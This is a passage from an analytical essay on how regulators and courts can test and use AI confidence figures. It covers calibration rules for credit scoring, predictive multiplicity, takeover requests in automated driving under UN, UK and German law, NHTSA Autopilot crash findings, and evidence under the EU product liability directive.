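A melanoma-detection program with 50% precision and 90% recall has an F1 score of 0.64, as does one with 90% precision and 50% recall, but the first misses a tenth of melanomas and the second misses half. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues note that reporting precision and recall separately reveals such differences. The Brier score can hide differences between programs in the same way, because it combines calibration with discrimination.

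The regulator would have to decide which groups are important enough to justify collecting extra test data. A test set can match the population by sex and by ethnicity and still include very few Black women. Matching every combination of characteristics takes far more data. In credit scoring, young applicants with little credit history might account for only 200 loans in the test set, too few for a reliable test of calibration.

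The acceptable result depends on how people use the system. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues suggest that a program that replaces dermatologists' check-ups should outperform dermatologists, while one that only supplements visits to a general practitioner could be less accurate. They conclude that uniform thresholds cannot work for all the systems the Act covers. Similarly, a confidence figure that a bank uses to skip human review should be more accurate than one it uses only to choose which applications staff read first.

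This conclusion is more convincing for accuracy than for calibration. There is no general answer to how many melanomas a program may miss, but stated probabilities should clearly match how often the predicted events happen. The regulator still has to decide how large a gap to tolerate and whether errors in one direction are worse. A lender loses money if a system understates the risk of default, while applicants may be refused a loan if it overstates the risk, so lenders and applicants may want different limits.

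### Equally accurate models that disagree about a person

Calibration describes groups, so a calibration test can't show whether one person's result depended on an arbitrary choice of model. Frohnapfel, Seyfert and colleagues (2026) study this problem in *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act*. Predictive multiplicity means that many models can have similar overall accuracy but give different answers about the same people. Which of these models a provider sells may depend on something as trivial as the random numbers used in training.

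They propose measuring the disagreement with a conflict ratio. The developer trains many models, keeps those whose accuracy is close to the best and has each of them assess the same person. If n₁ models predict default and n₀ predict repayment,

conflict ratio = min(n₁, n₀) / (n₁ + n₀).

The ratio is 0 if all the models agree and 0.5 if they are evenly split. If 90 of 200 models predict that Maria will default and 110 predict that she will repay, her ratio is 0.45. A lender that has only one of the 90 models would see only a prediction of default. Frohnapfel and colleagues recommend that providers give deployers a tool for calculating the ratio, and that deployers involve a person in cases where it is high.

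One experiment used American data on whether criminal defendants reoffended. It trained 500 decision trees (models that reach a prediction through a series of simple questions) of similar quality, and the trees were not unanimous for 48% of the people. An exhaustive search that found more than two million trees raised the share to 52%. A single dissenting tree is enough for a person to be counted, so these figures don't mean that the trees were evenly split on half the people. For this reason, the paper also proposes counting only people whose conflict ratio exceeds a chosen level, such as 0.4.

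The method is practical for small models but easy to manipulate. Frohnapfel and colleagues created artificial data in which half the cases were toss-ups. When they trained 10,000 models on the same sample, they greatly underestimated the conflict. They came much closer to the true level with only 200 models, each trained on a different random selection from that sample. A provider that wanted to report little conflict could therefore train all its models on identical data.

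The provider could also choose which models count as comparable. In an experiment on employment data, Frohnapfel and colleagues accepted models up to ten percentage points less accurate than the best, whose accuracy was 77.6%. A provider could fairly object that a model with 68% accuracy is not comparable to the best one. In some of their other tests, the margin was two points.

Frohnapfel and colleagues base their legal argument on Annex IV, which requires documentation of accuracy "for specific persons or groups of persons". They read this as covering individuals. The phrase could also mean kinds of people, such as children, which seems more natural because a provider usually doesn't know before a sale whom the system will assess. Frohnapfel and colleagues recognise this difficulty, and propose the tool partly because only the deployer may know who will be assessed.

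Neither a conflict ratio nor a calibration test can replace the other. Suppose 30% of applicants with a certain history default. Every model may predict that all of them will repay, because repayment is more likely. The conflict ratio is then 0, although the prediction is wrong 30% of the time. Two calibrated models can also give the same person different probabilities, as in the earlier example of routine and unusual cases. If one model gives Maria a 4% probability of default and another gives her 12%, and the lender refuses anyone above 8%, the choice of model decides whether she gets the loan. The lender needs calibrated probabilities to price its loans, and Maria could use evidence of conflict to contest a refusal.

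### Three designs for a calibration rule

Suppose a provider sells lenders a system that estimates the chance of default within a year. The lenders normally refuse anyone above 8%, though staff make occasional exceptions. The provider has 20,000 past loans with known outcomes:

| Predicted risk | Loans | Average prediction | Actual default rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 2% | 10,000 | 1.0% | 1.2% |
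| 2% to 5% | 6,000 | 3.5% | 3.9% |
| 5% to 8% | 3,500 | 6.5% | 7.8% |
| Above 8% | 500 | 12.0% | 17.0% |

The system predicted about 598 defaults, but 19% more occurred, for a total of 712. A regulator could require the provider to disclose these results, to produce them using a set method, or to keep the gaps between predicted and actual defaults below a numerical limit.

| | Disclosure | Required method | Numerical limit |
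|---|---|---|---|
| Who tests | The provider | The provider, with spot checks by the supervisor | The supervisor or an independent laboratory |
| Data | Past loans that the provider chooses and describes | All customers' loans from the latest complete year, plus a random sample of applicants just above the cut-off | Loans from several lenders that the provider has not seen |
| How often | Before sale and after major updates | Every year and before major updates | Every year, using several years of loans |
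| Main weakness | The provider can choose flattering data | A bad result has no automatic consequence | The limit may be too loose or fail good systems by chance |

**Disclosure** would be the easiest to introduce. The Commission can amend Annex IV's list of documents without revising the whole Act, so it could add a calibration curve to the documents authorities receive. Putting the curve in the instructions would also make it available to lenders and the public, because providers of credit-scoring systems have to put their instructions in an EU database. Lenders could use the curve to adjust their cut-offs. In the 5% to 8% band, actual defaults were 1.2 times the prediction, so a lender that wanted to refuse people with a true risk above 8% would need to set its cut-off at a predicted risk of about 6.7%.

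The provider could still choose years with few defaults or leave out lenders with poor results. The curve might also look good overall while the system misjudged people with little credit history, as in the experiment with false doubt. Some lenders wouldn't know how to read the curve, so disclosure works best when buyers are large banks with their own statisticians, and least well when a small lender buys a finished product.

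A required method would make results comparable. It would define default (for example, payments 90 days late), fix the bands and groups, and require a measure of discrimination and a confidence interval for each result. In the 5% to 8% band, the interval would run from about 6.9% to 8.7%, which excludes the predicted 6.5%, so the provider could not dismiss the gap as chance. The random sample of applicants just above the cut-off is important because the 500 loans in the top band were exceptions made by staff, and those borrowers may differ from the people the lenders refused.

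The provider would not have to wait a year for results on an update. It could run the new version on applications from a year earlier, whose outcomes are already known, as long as it had not used those loans in training. The supervisor could repeat the calculation on some of the data, since the Act already gives market surveillance authorities access to test data.

Making such a method binding would be difficult under the present Act. Article 15 only tells the Commission to encourage the development of measurement methods, and harmonised standards are voluntary. If the standards do not arrive or are inadequate, the Commission can adopt common specifications, and a provider that does not follow them must show that its own solution is equivalent. The method would also have to differ between fields, because a loan has a clear outcome within a year and many medical or educational predictions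 do not. Providers could tune their systems to the published bands, so the supervisor should sometimes check other bands.

**A numerical limit** would be the simplest to enforce, but it is easy to set badly. The system in the example has an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.006, far below the 0.03 that Rabanser and colleagues gave as the upper end of a realistic tolerance. A system that assigned every applicant a 1% risk would also pass a limit of 0.03, with an ECE of 0.026, even though the actual default rate was more than three times that risk. Because most people repay their loans, bad predictions can still produce small average gaps between predicted and actual default rates.

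The regulator could instead require that actual defaults in each band stay within 25% of the predicted number. The system in the example would fail because the top band had 42% more defaults than predicted. The other three bands would pass with gaps of 20%, 11% and 20%, but all in the same direction, which a bank supervisor would probably treat as a sign of systematic error. If defaults were independent, a perfectly calibrated system with 500 loans in the top band would fail by chance about 3% of the time, compared with about 28% for a smaller provider's system with 100 such loans. A recession could make every provider fail at once, as with banks' back-tests.

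The best starting point is to require a set test method and publication of the results. This avoids setting a limit before anyone knows what good systems can achieve, and it gives providers less freedom to choose their evidence than disclosure alone would. After several years, the supervisor could use the results to set a limit for credit scoring, with failure leading to an investigation rather than an automatic ban. Until then, the supervisor could still act on results like those in the example, because a provider that knows its system understates defaults by about a sixth would struggle to argue that the system has an appropriate level of accuracy.

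## Automated driving: a system's own warning that shifts responsibility

EU regulators have not yet decided how to test a stated probability, but British and German traffic law already gives legal weight to a simpler kind of report. Some cars can drive themselves on motorways and signal the person at the wheel to take over when they are about to reach their limits. That signal affects what the person must do and who may be to blame for a crash.

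A takeover request resembles abstention, except that a car at motorway speed has to keep driving until someone takes over or it has brought itself to a standstill. The car also makes requests for reasons other than doubt, such as when its exit is coming up or the driver unbuckles the seat belt.

At level 2 of driving automation, the car steers and controls its speed, but the driver must watch the road all the time. At level 3, the car does all the driving in some conditions, and the driver must be ready to take over when asked.

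### The handover sequence

The United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) sets the timing for automated lane keeping systems. These drive at up to 130 km/h on roads that are closed to pedestrians and cyclists and have a barrier between the two directions of traffic. The United Nations (2020) treaty record lists 57 parties to the regulation, which first took effect in January 2021. Under the version in force from January 2023, a handover has four steps:

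1. The car detects that it will need the driver. If it knows of the reason in advance, as with a motorway exit, it must ask early enough to stop before that point if nobody responds. For roadworks, bad weather, missing lane markings or a fault in the system, it must ask as soon as it detects the problem.
2. It issues a request, called a transition demand, using a visual signal and a sound or vibration. Any film or game on the car's own screens stops. Within four seconds the warning must become stronger and, if the car is moving, include vibration.
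3. It keeps driving and gives the driver at least ten seconds to respond. It may slow down, but it generally must not stop unless the traffic situation requires it.
4. If nobody takes over, it begins a "minimum risk manoeuvre". It switches on its hazard lights and brakes to a standstill in the safest place it can reach, which may be its own lane.

After a severe failure, the car may skip the wait and begin to stop immediately.

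At 130 km/h, a car travels 36.1 metres a second. It covers 361 metres in ten seconds, and braking at 4 m/s², normally the hardest braking the regulation allows in this manoeuvre, takes another

36.1² / (2 × 4) = 163 metres.

A car that kept its speed during the wait would therefore have to ask at least 524 metres before the exit.

A request for the driver to take over comes too late if an obstacle appears suddenly. The regulation requires sensors that reach at least 150 metres ahead at 130 km/h, which is about four seconds of driving. If the car first detects a stationary lorry at that distance, it will reach the lorry before the ten seconds are up, so it has to brake by itself. At 5 m/s², it would stop in 130 metres. The system must avoid any reasonably foreseeable and preventable collision, even after it has issued a warning.

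The car must also check that someone is available to take over, by detecting at least two signs of this, such as blinking and deliberate head movements, within the last 30 seconds. Otherwise it must warn the driver immediately and issue a transition demand within 15 seconds. If a driver lost consciousness just after showing both signs, a car that took the full time allowed would not begin its stop until at least 55 seconds later. At top speed, it would have travelled about two kilometres by then.

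### Responsibility in Britain

The UK's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* defines a "user-in-charge" as a person who is in a position to control a self-driving vehicle but is not controlling it. Under *Criminal liability for vehicle use* (2024), the second part of the Act, a user-in-charge is generally not guilty of offences that arise from the way the vehicle drives, such as speeding. They can still commit other offences, for example by using a vehicle that is obviously in a dangerous state.

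After a transition demand, this immunity lasts until the person takes control or the transition period runs out. The government must set requirements designed to make the period long enough for the person to prepare and take over, and to keep the vehicle driving safely and legally in the meantime. The Act itself doesn't fix the period in seconds.

Once the period has ended, prosecutors can treat the person as the driver even if they never touched the wheel. But the person stays immune if the offence happens because the vehicle failed to deal safely with their lack of response. So someone who sleeps through a demand may have a defence if the car then swerves across two lanes instead of stopping safely.

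The Act also covers a handover that comes too late to prevent a crash. Suppose a car drives too close to a lorry, then signals the person to take over, and they take the wheel half a second before the collision. They are now the driver, but they commit no offence if the crash results from what the car did earlier and their driving since taking over has met the standard of a careful and competent driver.

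In court, the person has to prove that they were the user-in-charge and that no valid demand had run out. To rely on the exception for when the car responds unsafely to their failure to act, they need only enough evidence to raise the issue, and the prosecution must then disprove it beyond reasonable doubt. In both cases, the person will depend heavily on the car's records.

An "authorised self-driving entity", a company named in the vehicle's authorisation, is responsible for keeping the vehicle safe and legal. The government can suspend the authorisation if the vehicle breaks a traffic law. Under an Act of 2018, the insurer is generally the first to compensate the victim when an insured automated vehicle causes an accident while driving itself.

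The section of the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* that defines a user-in-charge was not yet in force when the Act became law. The government can't authorise any vehicle under the Act until Parliament has approved a statement of safety principles. In 2025, the government planned to have the full scheme running in the second half of 2027.

### Responsibility in Germany

Germany added rules on these systems to its Road Traffic Act in June 2017, according to a research paper from the Bundestag, the German parliament. The reinsurer Gen Re explains that the person who switches the system on legally remains the driver, although they may turn their attention away from the traffic. They must stay alert enough to take over without delay when the car prompts them to, or when they notice, or obvious circumstances should make them notice, that the conditions for using the system no longer hold.

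German law does not define "without delay" in seconds. According to a Bundestag paper, the phrase means without culpable hesitation, which depends on the case. If a car crashes six seconds into a ten-second takeover request while the person is finishing an email, they would still be immune under the UK Act, but a German court could ask whether six seconds was too long.

| Moment | UK: criminal liability | Germany: the driver's duty |
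|---|---|---|
| Before a request | Immune for the way the car drives | May turn away, but must take over if the conditions for using the system obviously no longer hold |
| During the request | Immune until they take control or the time runs out | Must take over without culpable hesitation |
| After the time runs out | Liable as the driver, unless the car deals unsafely with the lack of response | Probably at fault if the delay caused harm |

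Crash victims in Germany can claim compensation without proving that the driver reacted too slowly. According to the Bundestag's research service, the liability of the vehicle's keeper doesn't depend on fault, while the driver's does. Drivers can escape liability by showing that they were not at fault, so the timing of the system's request to take over matters most to them.

Before the law passed, the Bundesrat, which represents Germany's states, objected that the bill shifted the remaining risks largely onto the driver, according to a Bundestag document. The consumer federation vzbv complained in *Rechtssicher Fahren mit automatisierten Fahrzeugen* (2017) that the bill did not define a timely request. The final law requires the car to leave "sufficient" time but does not specify how much. The ten seconds in the UN regulation only partly fill this gap, because they determine when the car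 may begin its stop, not how long the driver may wait.

### What the car records

A car approved under the UN regulation must have a recorder that logs each transition demand and the reason for it, such as a planned event, an unplanned event, a system failure or an unavailable driver. It also logs when the system switches on or off, how the driver took over, and any emergency manoeuvre, minimum risk manoeuvre or detected collision. Each entry includes the time and the software version, which would help an auditor of any AI system that changes with updates. The driver can't switch the system on unless the recorder is working.

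The timestamps need only be accurate to within one second. This is enough to check a ten-second wait, but not always enough to tell whether a car gave up control 0.5 or 1.5 seconds before impact. If two entries have the same timestamp, the recorder must show which came first.

German law also requires the car to store its position and the time whenever control passes between the driver and the system, the system prompts the driver to take over, or a technical fault occurs. The data must normally be deleted after six months, or after three years if the car was in an accident. The UK Act leaves the details of data collection to regulations.

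None of these rules requires the car to record a probability. An investigator can find out that the car issued a request for help at 14:03:20 because of an unplanned event, but not necessarily how uncertain the system was in the minute before.

### Less than a second before impact

A US investigation of Tesla's Autopilot, a level 2 system, shows why the timing of a handover matters. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator, analysed 16 crashes involving Autopilot in which the car hit emergency or road maintenance vehicles. NHTSA's *Autopilot & First Responder Scenes* (2022) reports that, on average, "Autopilot aborted vehicle control less than one second prior to the first impact."

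The document does not explain why Autopilot switched off, and the finding is not evidence that Tesla wanted to avoid blame. A system that detects an obstacle very late may also switch off very late. The figure is an average, so Autopilot could have switched off earlier in some of the crashes. The driver of a level 2 car is supposed to supervise it throughout, so switching off did not give the driver a new duty.

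The drivers could have seen the danger before the car handed control back to them. In the crashes with video, the scene would have been visible for an average of eight seconds before impact. In the 11 crashes with more detailed data, no driver took evasive action between five and two seconds before impact, although all had their hands on the wheel. Nine of the 11 cars gave no alert about the driver's engagement until the final minute before impact, and four of those nine gave none at all during that use of Autopilot.

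A driver can also switch off part of a system without realising it. NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) describes 55 crashes in which the driver appeared to have accidentally turned off Autopilot's steering while its cruise control stayed on. In 43 of them, the crash came less than five seconds later. The UN regulation guards against this in the systems it covers. When the system switches off, it must alert the driver, and it may not automatically activate another function that keeps steering the car or controlling its speed.

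### The 30-second rule

A crash stays in US regulators' records even if the driving system switches off at the last second. NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), in effect since June 2025, counts a system as engaged if it was on at any time from 30 seconds before the crash until the crash ended. A failed attempt to switch it on during that period also counts.

Companies must report a serious crash within five days of learning of it. For level 2 systems, a crash is serious if someone died or went to hospital for treatment, an airbag inflated, or a vehicle hit a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user. For level 3 and above, a crash also counts as serious if a vehicle had to be towed away, and companies must report many less serious crashes monthly. The order runs for three years from its issue in 2025.

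If the rule considered only the moment of impact, it would not cover a crash in which the system switched off one second earlier. With a 30-second window, a system driving at 110 km/h would have to hand over control more than 900 metres before the crash to fall outside the rule. A driver who received a clear warning that early would usually have time to act on it. The window therefore removes most of the benefit of a last-moment warning, and nobody has to prove why the system gave it.

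The window determines which crashes companies report, not who is at fault. It will include some crashes in which the driver took control 25 seconds before the crash and then made an unrelated mistake. This is acceptable in a reporting rule because investigators can look at each case, but making the company pay for every such crash would be unfair.

Companies also can't report crashes they don't know about. NHTSA found that Tesla largely received automatic crash data only when airbags or similar devices deployed, and that airbags deployed in 18% of the crashes police reported in 2021. A company whose cars send more data may therefore report more crashes than a competitor, even if its cars are just as safe.

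A time window could also help in judging other AI systems. Suppose a hospital monitor reports 95% confidence all night that a patient is stable, then drops to 40% a minute before the patient's heart stops. A regulator could judge the monitor by the confidence it reported while staff still had time to help, and disregard the final minute.

### Easier to regulate than a probability

A transition demand is a single event at a specific time, and the law requires a particular person to respond to it. A court can decide whether the car issued one without the thousands of comparable cases it would need to judge whether a system's stated confidence of 80% was accurate. The user of such a system usually has no equivalent rule about when to step in.

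The difficult question of how much doubt is too much remains, but the maker answers it when it designs the car. The UN regulation requires the system to recognise every situation in which it needs the driver, and the maker must declare the types of situation that trigger a request. The regulation doesn't set a level of confidence below which the car must ask. A maker can choose a cautious setting or a relaxed one, as in this invented example for 10,000 hours of driving in which the car really needs the driver ten times:

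| Setting | Needed requests made | Needed requests missed | Needless requests | Stops if drivers ignore 1% of requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 10 | 0 | 490 | 5 |
| Relaxed | 9 | 1 | 21 | 0.3 |

The cautious setting never misses a needed request, but 98% of its requests are unnecessary. If drivers got used to this and ignored 3% of the requests, the car would make 15 stops instead of five, some of them perhaps in a motorway lane. Which setting is better depends on how dangerous such a stop is compared with a missed request. An auditor would need to know both the share of needed requests the car makes and the share of its requests that are needed.

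A maker may be tempted to choose the cautious setting because a demand that expires can shift criminal liability to the user. The UK Act limits this temptation by requiring the car to cope safely if nobody responds, so issuing a demand does not end the maker's responsibility for what the car does next.

Missed requests are harder to find than needless ones because the recorder has no entry for a request the car never made. Investigators can look for indirect signs, such as a collision, an emergency manoeuvre or a driver suddenly taking the wheel without a request. If the car makes no request, a user-in-charge generally stays immune under the UK Act, while a German driver may be at fault for missing an obvious problem.

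Even a timely request may fail if the person reacts slowly. In 135 Tesla crashes for which NHTSA could identify the driver's response, 82% of drivers did not brake or braked less than a second before impact. NHTSA could measure how long the hazard was visible in 109 crashes, and in 59 of those an attentive driver could have seen it for at least five seconds. These figures overstate how often drivers react too late, because drivers who reacted in time mostly didn't crash. They also come from a level 2 system, in which drivers had to notice the danger themselves, so they do not show how people respond to a clear request with ten seconds' notice.

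A longer wait would give drivers who respond slowly more time, but the car has to drive safely until the wait ends. It may be least able to do that when fog or a failing sensor is the reason for the request.

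## EU product liability: a logged confidence figure as evidence

If a diagnostic program injures someone in the EU, a court will have to decide what the program's confidence figure proves. Nobody has settled this in advance, as lawmakers in Britain and Germany did for how a takeover request changes a driver's responsibility. New rules will apply to products that reach the market from 9 December 2026.

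The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) replaces a 1985 directive and makes manufacturers liable for defective products even when they are not at fault. The injured person, or claimant, must prove that the product was defective, that they suffered damage and that the defect caused the damage.

The old directive did not mention software, and lawyers disagreed about whether it applied. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) lists software as a product. Its recitals add that this includes AI systems and cloud programs, and that an AI provider counts as a manufacturer. Products already on the market stay under the old rules. However, the recitals treat an update that substantially modifies a program as a new supply, so a program sold in 2025 could probably come under the new rules through such an update in 2027.

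### Defects, harms and defences

A product is defective if it lacks the safety that "a person is entitled to expect" or that the law requires. The standard is what the public at large may expect, whatever the particular patient or doctor believed. A court has to consider all the circumstances, and several of those on the directive's list could involve a confidence figure:

- how the manufacturer presents the product, including its labelling and instructions
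- how people can reasonably be expected to use it
- whether it can go on learning after the sale
- which safety rules apply to it
- whether it failed at its purpose, if that purpose is to prevent damage

A manufacturer might object that a confidence figure is only information, which the recitals exclude. In 2021, the Court of Justice of the European Union held that a newspaper was not a defective product even though its health column told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for hours instead of minutes (case C-65/20). The objection is weak for a diagnostic program, because the program calculates its figure for one patient and the recitals cover software that causes damage when it runs. It is stronger for a general chatbot that answers a medical question, and courts will have to decide which outputs count as information.

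The directive covers death and personal injury, including medically recognised psychological harm. It also covers the loss or corruption of data not used for work, and damage to property other than the defective product itself and property used only for work.

A manufacturer can escape liability by proving one of several defences. The most relevant ones are narrower for software than they first appear:

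| What the manufacturer must prove | Limit |
|---|---|
| The defect probably arose after the product reached the market | Fails if the cause is software, an update or a missing safety update within the manufacturer's control |
| The defect resulted from obeying a legal requirement | The requirement itself must have caused the defect |
| Nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time | The test is the most advanced knowledge accessible, not what the manufacturer knew |

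The last of these, the development risk defence, would rarely excuse misleading confidence figures. Comparing stated confidence with outcomes is a standard technique, so a manufacturer that never did it could hardly argue that the problem was impossible to discover. The defence might still work if the program failed only on a kind of patient so rare that no available data could have revealed the failure.

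A manufacturer can't exclude its liability to the patient by contract. If it later corrects the program, the existence of the better version does not by itself prove that the earlier one was defective. This is sensible, because otherwise every recalibration would look like an admission of a defect and manufacturers would have a reason to delay it.

### Which countries are ready

The directive takes effect through national laws, which were due by 9 December 2026. The law firm Reed Smith surveyed all 27 member states in August. Its *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) lists Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania as finished and twelve others as having drafts. The firm found no public sign of progress in Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal or Spain.

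Germany has since joined the first group. Its parliament scheduled the vote for 8 October (Hausding, 2026, *Abstimmung über Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts*), and Nicolas (2026, *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*) reports that the law passed and applies from 9 December. Sweden will be late, since the bill that a parliamentary committee backed would take effect on 1 January 2027 (Sveriges riksdag, 2026, *Civilutskottet säger ja till en ny produktansvarslag*). Five days before the deadline, Austria's government had not yet sent a bill to parliament (Januschewsky, 2026, *Neue Produkthaftung*).

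These delays matter to patients because nobody can enforce a directive directly against a private company. If a country hasn't passed a new law, its courts must interpret existing law in line with the directive as far as the wording of that law allows, but this may not create a new right to evidence.

National laws will also differ somewhat once all of them are in force. Lawyers at the firm Covington compare them in *EU Member States Begin Rolling Out New Product Liability Rules* (Freeman, Oberschelp de Meneses and colleagues, 2025; updated August 2026). They note that Finland's draft has no development risk defence, while Germany, the Netherlands and several others keep it.

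### Getting the evidence

A patient usually has no access to a program's logs or test results. Under Article 9, a patient who has sued and presented enough facts and evidence to make the claim plausible can ask the court to order disclosure. The manufacturer must then hand over relevant evidence "at the defendant's disposal", as far as is necessary and proportionate. It can't refuse merely because the material is a trade secret, though the court can limit who sees it. The manufacturer can also ask for evidence from the patient, such as medical records.

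The court can require the manufacturer to present the evidence in a form that is easy to understand. A million lines of logged confidence figures would be useless to most judges. According to the recitals, evidence includes documents the defendant has to create by compiling or classifying what it already has. A court could therefore order a table that groups past results into confidence bands and shows how many in each band were wrong.

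Countries differ on how far this goes. Denmark's draft expressly allows orders for newly compiled documents, as Freeman and colleagues report, but Finland's draft lets courts decide only how a party presents existing evidence. A Finnish patient might receive the raw logs and have to pay an expert to produce the table.

Even a willing manufacturer may be unable to produce a calibration table, because it may have the confidence figures while hospitals have the later diagnoses. The directive leaves disclosure by third parties such as hospitals to national law. Complaints won't supply all the missing diagnoses, because many errors go unreported.

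The directive also helps the patient with proof. In five situations, a court must presume part of the case unless the manufacturer proves otherwise:

| Situation | What the court presumes |
|---|---|
| The manufacturer fails to disclose evidence that it has to disclose | Defect |
| The product breaches a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm | Defect |
| An obvious malfunction during normal or foreseeable use caused the harm | Defect |
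| The product is defective and the harm is typical of that defect | Causation |
| Proof is excessively difficult despite disclosure, and a defect or causal link is likely | Defect, causation or both |

A missed tumour is not normally an obvious malfunction, because good programs and good doctors miss some tumours. The recitals give an exploding glass bottle as an example of an obvious malfunction. A program that analysed the wrong patient's scan would be closer to that example.

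The presumption for excessive difficulty could matter most for AI. The recitals list machine learning as a source of complexity, and a patient does not have to explain how the system works or why that makes the case hard to prove. The patient still has to show that a defect or a causal link is "likely". The directive gives no percentage, but the recitals contrast this standard with the high degree of probability that national courts often require. Reed Smith reports that Finland and Sweden use less demanding wording than "excessive difficulties" in their proposals. This may conflict with the directive, which generally bars countries from adopting stricter or looser rules than its own.

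### A missed tumour and three different logs

Suppose Anna has a scan because of pain in her side. A diagnostic program reports "no tumour" and her doctor sends her home. A year later, another hospital finds a tumour that was visible on the first scan, and she needs much more severe treatment than she would have needed a year earlier. She sues the program's manufacturer. The case depends partly on the confidence figure the program logged for her scan, and just as much on what happened to similar patients who received the same figure.

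Assume that an expert can identify 400 of them, with symptoms and scans like Anna's. The expert might find any of the following:

| Confidence in "no tumour" | Tumours that the figure implies | Tumours found | Assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 97% | 12 | 12 | Accurate |
| 97% | 12 | 48 | Much too confident |
| 55% | 180 | 180 | Accurate |
| 55% | 180 | 20 | Much too doubtful |

**The program logged 97%.** The entry proves that the program reported high confidence in Anna's result, but not that the program was defective, since three in every hundred such results are expected to be wrong. If the expert finds 12 tumours among the 400 patients (3%), the figure was accurate and helps the manufacturer. Anna would then need other evidence of a defect, perhaps radiologists' testimony that the tumour was too large for any acceptable program to miss.

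If the expert finds 48 tumours, the log helps Anna a great deal. With a true risk of 3%, the number would typically be within three or four of 12, so chance can't explain the result. The manufacturer presented a 12% risk as a 3% risk, and a court could well conclude that the public is entitled to expect better from a medical product. The figure may also help to prove causation. If the hospital orders a second scan whenever the risk exceeds 5%, the false 3% explains why nobody ordered one for Anna. She would still need medical evidence that earlier treatment would have prevented her injury, unless the court presumes causation because the harm is typical of the defect.

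The outcome of the case could depend on which patients are treated as similar to Anna. In a screening programme where six in 1,000 people have a tumour, a patient whose scan is accurately rated 97% likely to be clear still has a 3% risk, five times the average. In that setting, Anna could use the log to argue that the program should have flagged her scan.

**The program logged 55% and displayed a warning, which the doctor overrode.** The entry proves that the program reported low confidence and that the doctor had a chance to act on it. This helps the manufacturer, and it helps Anna if she also sues the hospital for negligence. If the 55% was accurate, the doctor sent home a patient with a 45% chance of having a tumour.

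The program could still be defective despite the warning, because the recitals state that warnings cannot make an otherwise defective product safe. A court could ask why the program reported "no tumour" at all when its own figure implied almost an even chance of one, and how often the warning appeared. If the expert finds only 20 tumours among the 400 patients, 95% of the warnings were false alarms, and doctors could be expected to start ignoring them. The recitals include foreseeable lapses of concentration in a product's reasonably foreseeable use. To show that doctors did ignore the warnings, Anna would need the hospital's records of how often they overrode them and what they saw on the screen.

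Suppose Anna's losses come to €200,000 and the court thinks the doctor was equally to blame. If the program was defective and the defect contributed to her injury, the manufacturer owes her the full €200,000, because a third party's mistake doesn't reduce its liability to her. Only a mistake of Anna's own, such as ignoring a letter that asked her to return for another scan, could reduce the award. The manufacturer can try to recover part of the money from the hospital under national law. If the program was not defective, the manufacturer owes her nothing.

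**The program kept no confidence figure.** The missing entry proves very little by itself, because the program may never have calculated a figure or may have discarded it. The gap helps the manufacturer at first, since Anna can't show that the program was overconfident about her, but it also leaves the manufacturer unable to show that the program reported any uncertainty.

The manufacturer's failure to disclose the figure probably would not lead the court to presume a defect, since the duty to disclose covers only evidence that the manufacturer has. The court might decide differently if the manufacturer deleted the figure after learning of Anna's claim, though national law determines the penalties for this.

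She could also argue that the missing figure breaches a safety rule. According to the recitals, a court should presume a defect if a product lacks the means to log its operation "as required under Union or national law". But the EU AI Act's logging duty doesn't generally cover confidence figures, and it won't apply to medical devices until August 2028. A manufacturer that records the time, software version and result may have broken no rule.

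An expert can sometimes recover the missing figure by running the program on the scan again, if the hospital still has the scan and the manufacturer still has that version of the program. A conventional image classifier will usually give the same output, but with a language model the expert might need many runs to find a typical range. Running the program goes beyond compiling existing documents, so Anna may have to rely on national rules about court-appointed experts.

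If that fails, she can rely on results for other patients. Suppose the manufacturer claims in the instructions that the program finds 90% of tumours, but it found only 70 of 100 tumours like hers. This would be good evidence that a defect is likely, whatever confidence figure the program gave for her own result. Together with the system's complexity, it might be enough for the court to presume a defect.

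### Low confidence as a shield

A manufacturer that reads the example above may decide to have its program report low confidence more often. If it lowered every figure to 55%, the log would show low confidence for each missed tumour. The directive makes this tactic less effective but doesn't eliminate it.

A product's presentation includes the manufacturer's instructions as well as the number on the screen. If the manufacturer promises in the instructions that the program can safely clear patients, a court can weigh that promise against a warning on every scan. The court can also distinguish between a figure that the doctor saw and one that was only in the log. A hidden 55% would be dangerous evidence for the manufacturer because it would show that the program had information about the risk that the doctor never received.

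Indiscriminate warnings are easy to detect once the court orders disclosure. Suppose a program attaches a warning to each of 10,000 scans and misses a tumour in 100 of them. The manufacturer could truthfully say that every error came with a warning, but only 1% of the warnings would have been justified.

Understated confidence can also injure people. If it leads a doctor to order an unnecessary biopsy and the patient suffers complications, the patient may have a claim. It also hurts sales, since few hospitals will pay for a program that never reports high confidence.

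The tactic could still succeed if the manufacturer lowers confidence only for patients who are likely to sue, or for a group with too few known outcomes to test. The same weakness concealed the altered loan model's falsely low confidence for 2% of applicants. A patient's lawyer would have to request results for the right group, and the court would have to accept the request as proportionate.

### No record at all

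Logged confidence figures help a manufacturer defend itself if they are accurate, and help the patient's case if they are misleading. A manufacturer that suspects its figures are misleading may therefore be safer discarding them, while one with accurate figures has a reason to keep them. A court could take this into account when it decides whether a defect is likely, but the directive doesn't tell it to.

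Delay also benefits the manufacturer. A patient has three years to sue from when they knew, or should have known, about the damage, the defect and who is liable. The right to compensation normally ends ten years after the product reached the market, or 25 years if an injury was slow to appear. A manufacturer that kept its logs only for the AI Act's minimum of six months would no longer have the log of Anna's scan by the time the second hospital found her tumour.

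The law could close most of this gap by requiring that every confidence figure a medical program calculates be stored for as long as patients can sue. A program that could not store the figure would then breach a safety rule, and the court would presume a defect. The records would take up little space, because a figure and a timestamp need only a few bytes. The main drawback would be the risk to privacy, since the manufacturer or hospital would have to keep a link to the patient for years. A rule could reduce that risk by having the hospital keep the link and the manufacturer keep only a coded record.

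Such a rule would have to specify which confidence figure must be logged. Many programs calculate several internal scores before they reach a result, and a manufacturer could store one that would not count against it. The record should include the figure that determined the result or triggered the warning, what the user saw, and the software version.

### Why a refused loan falls outside

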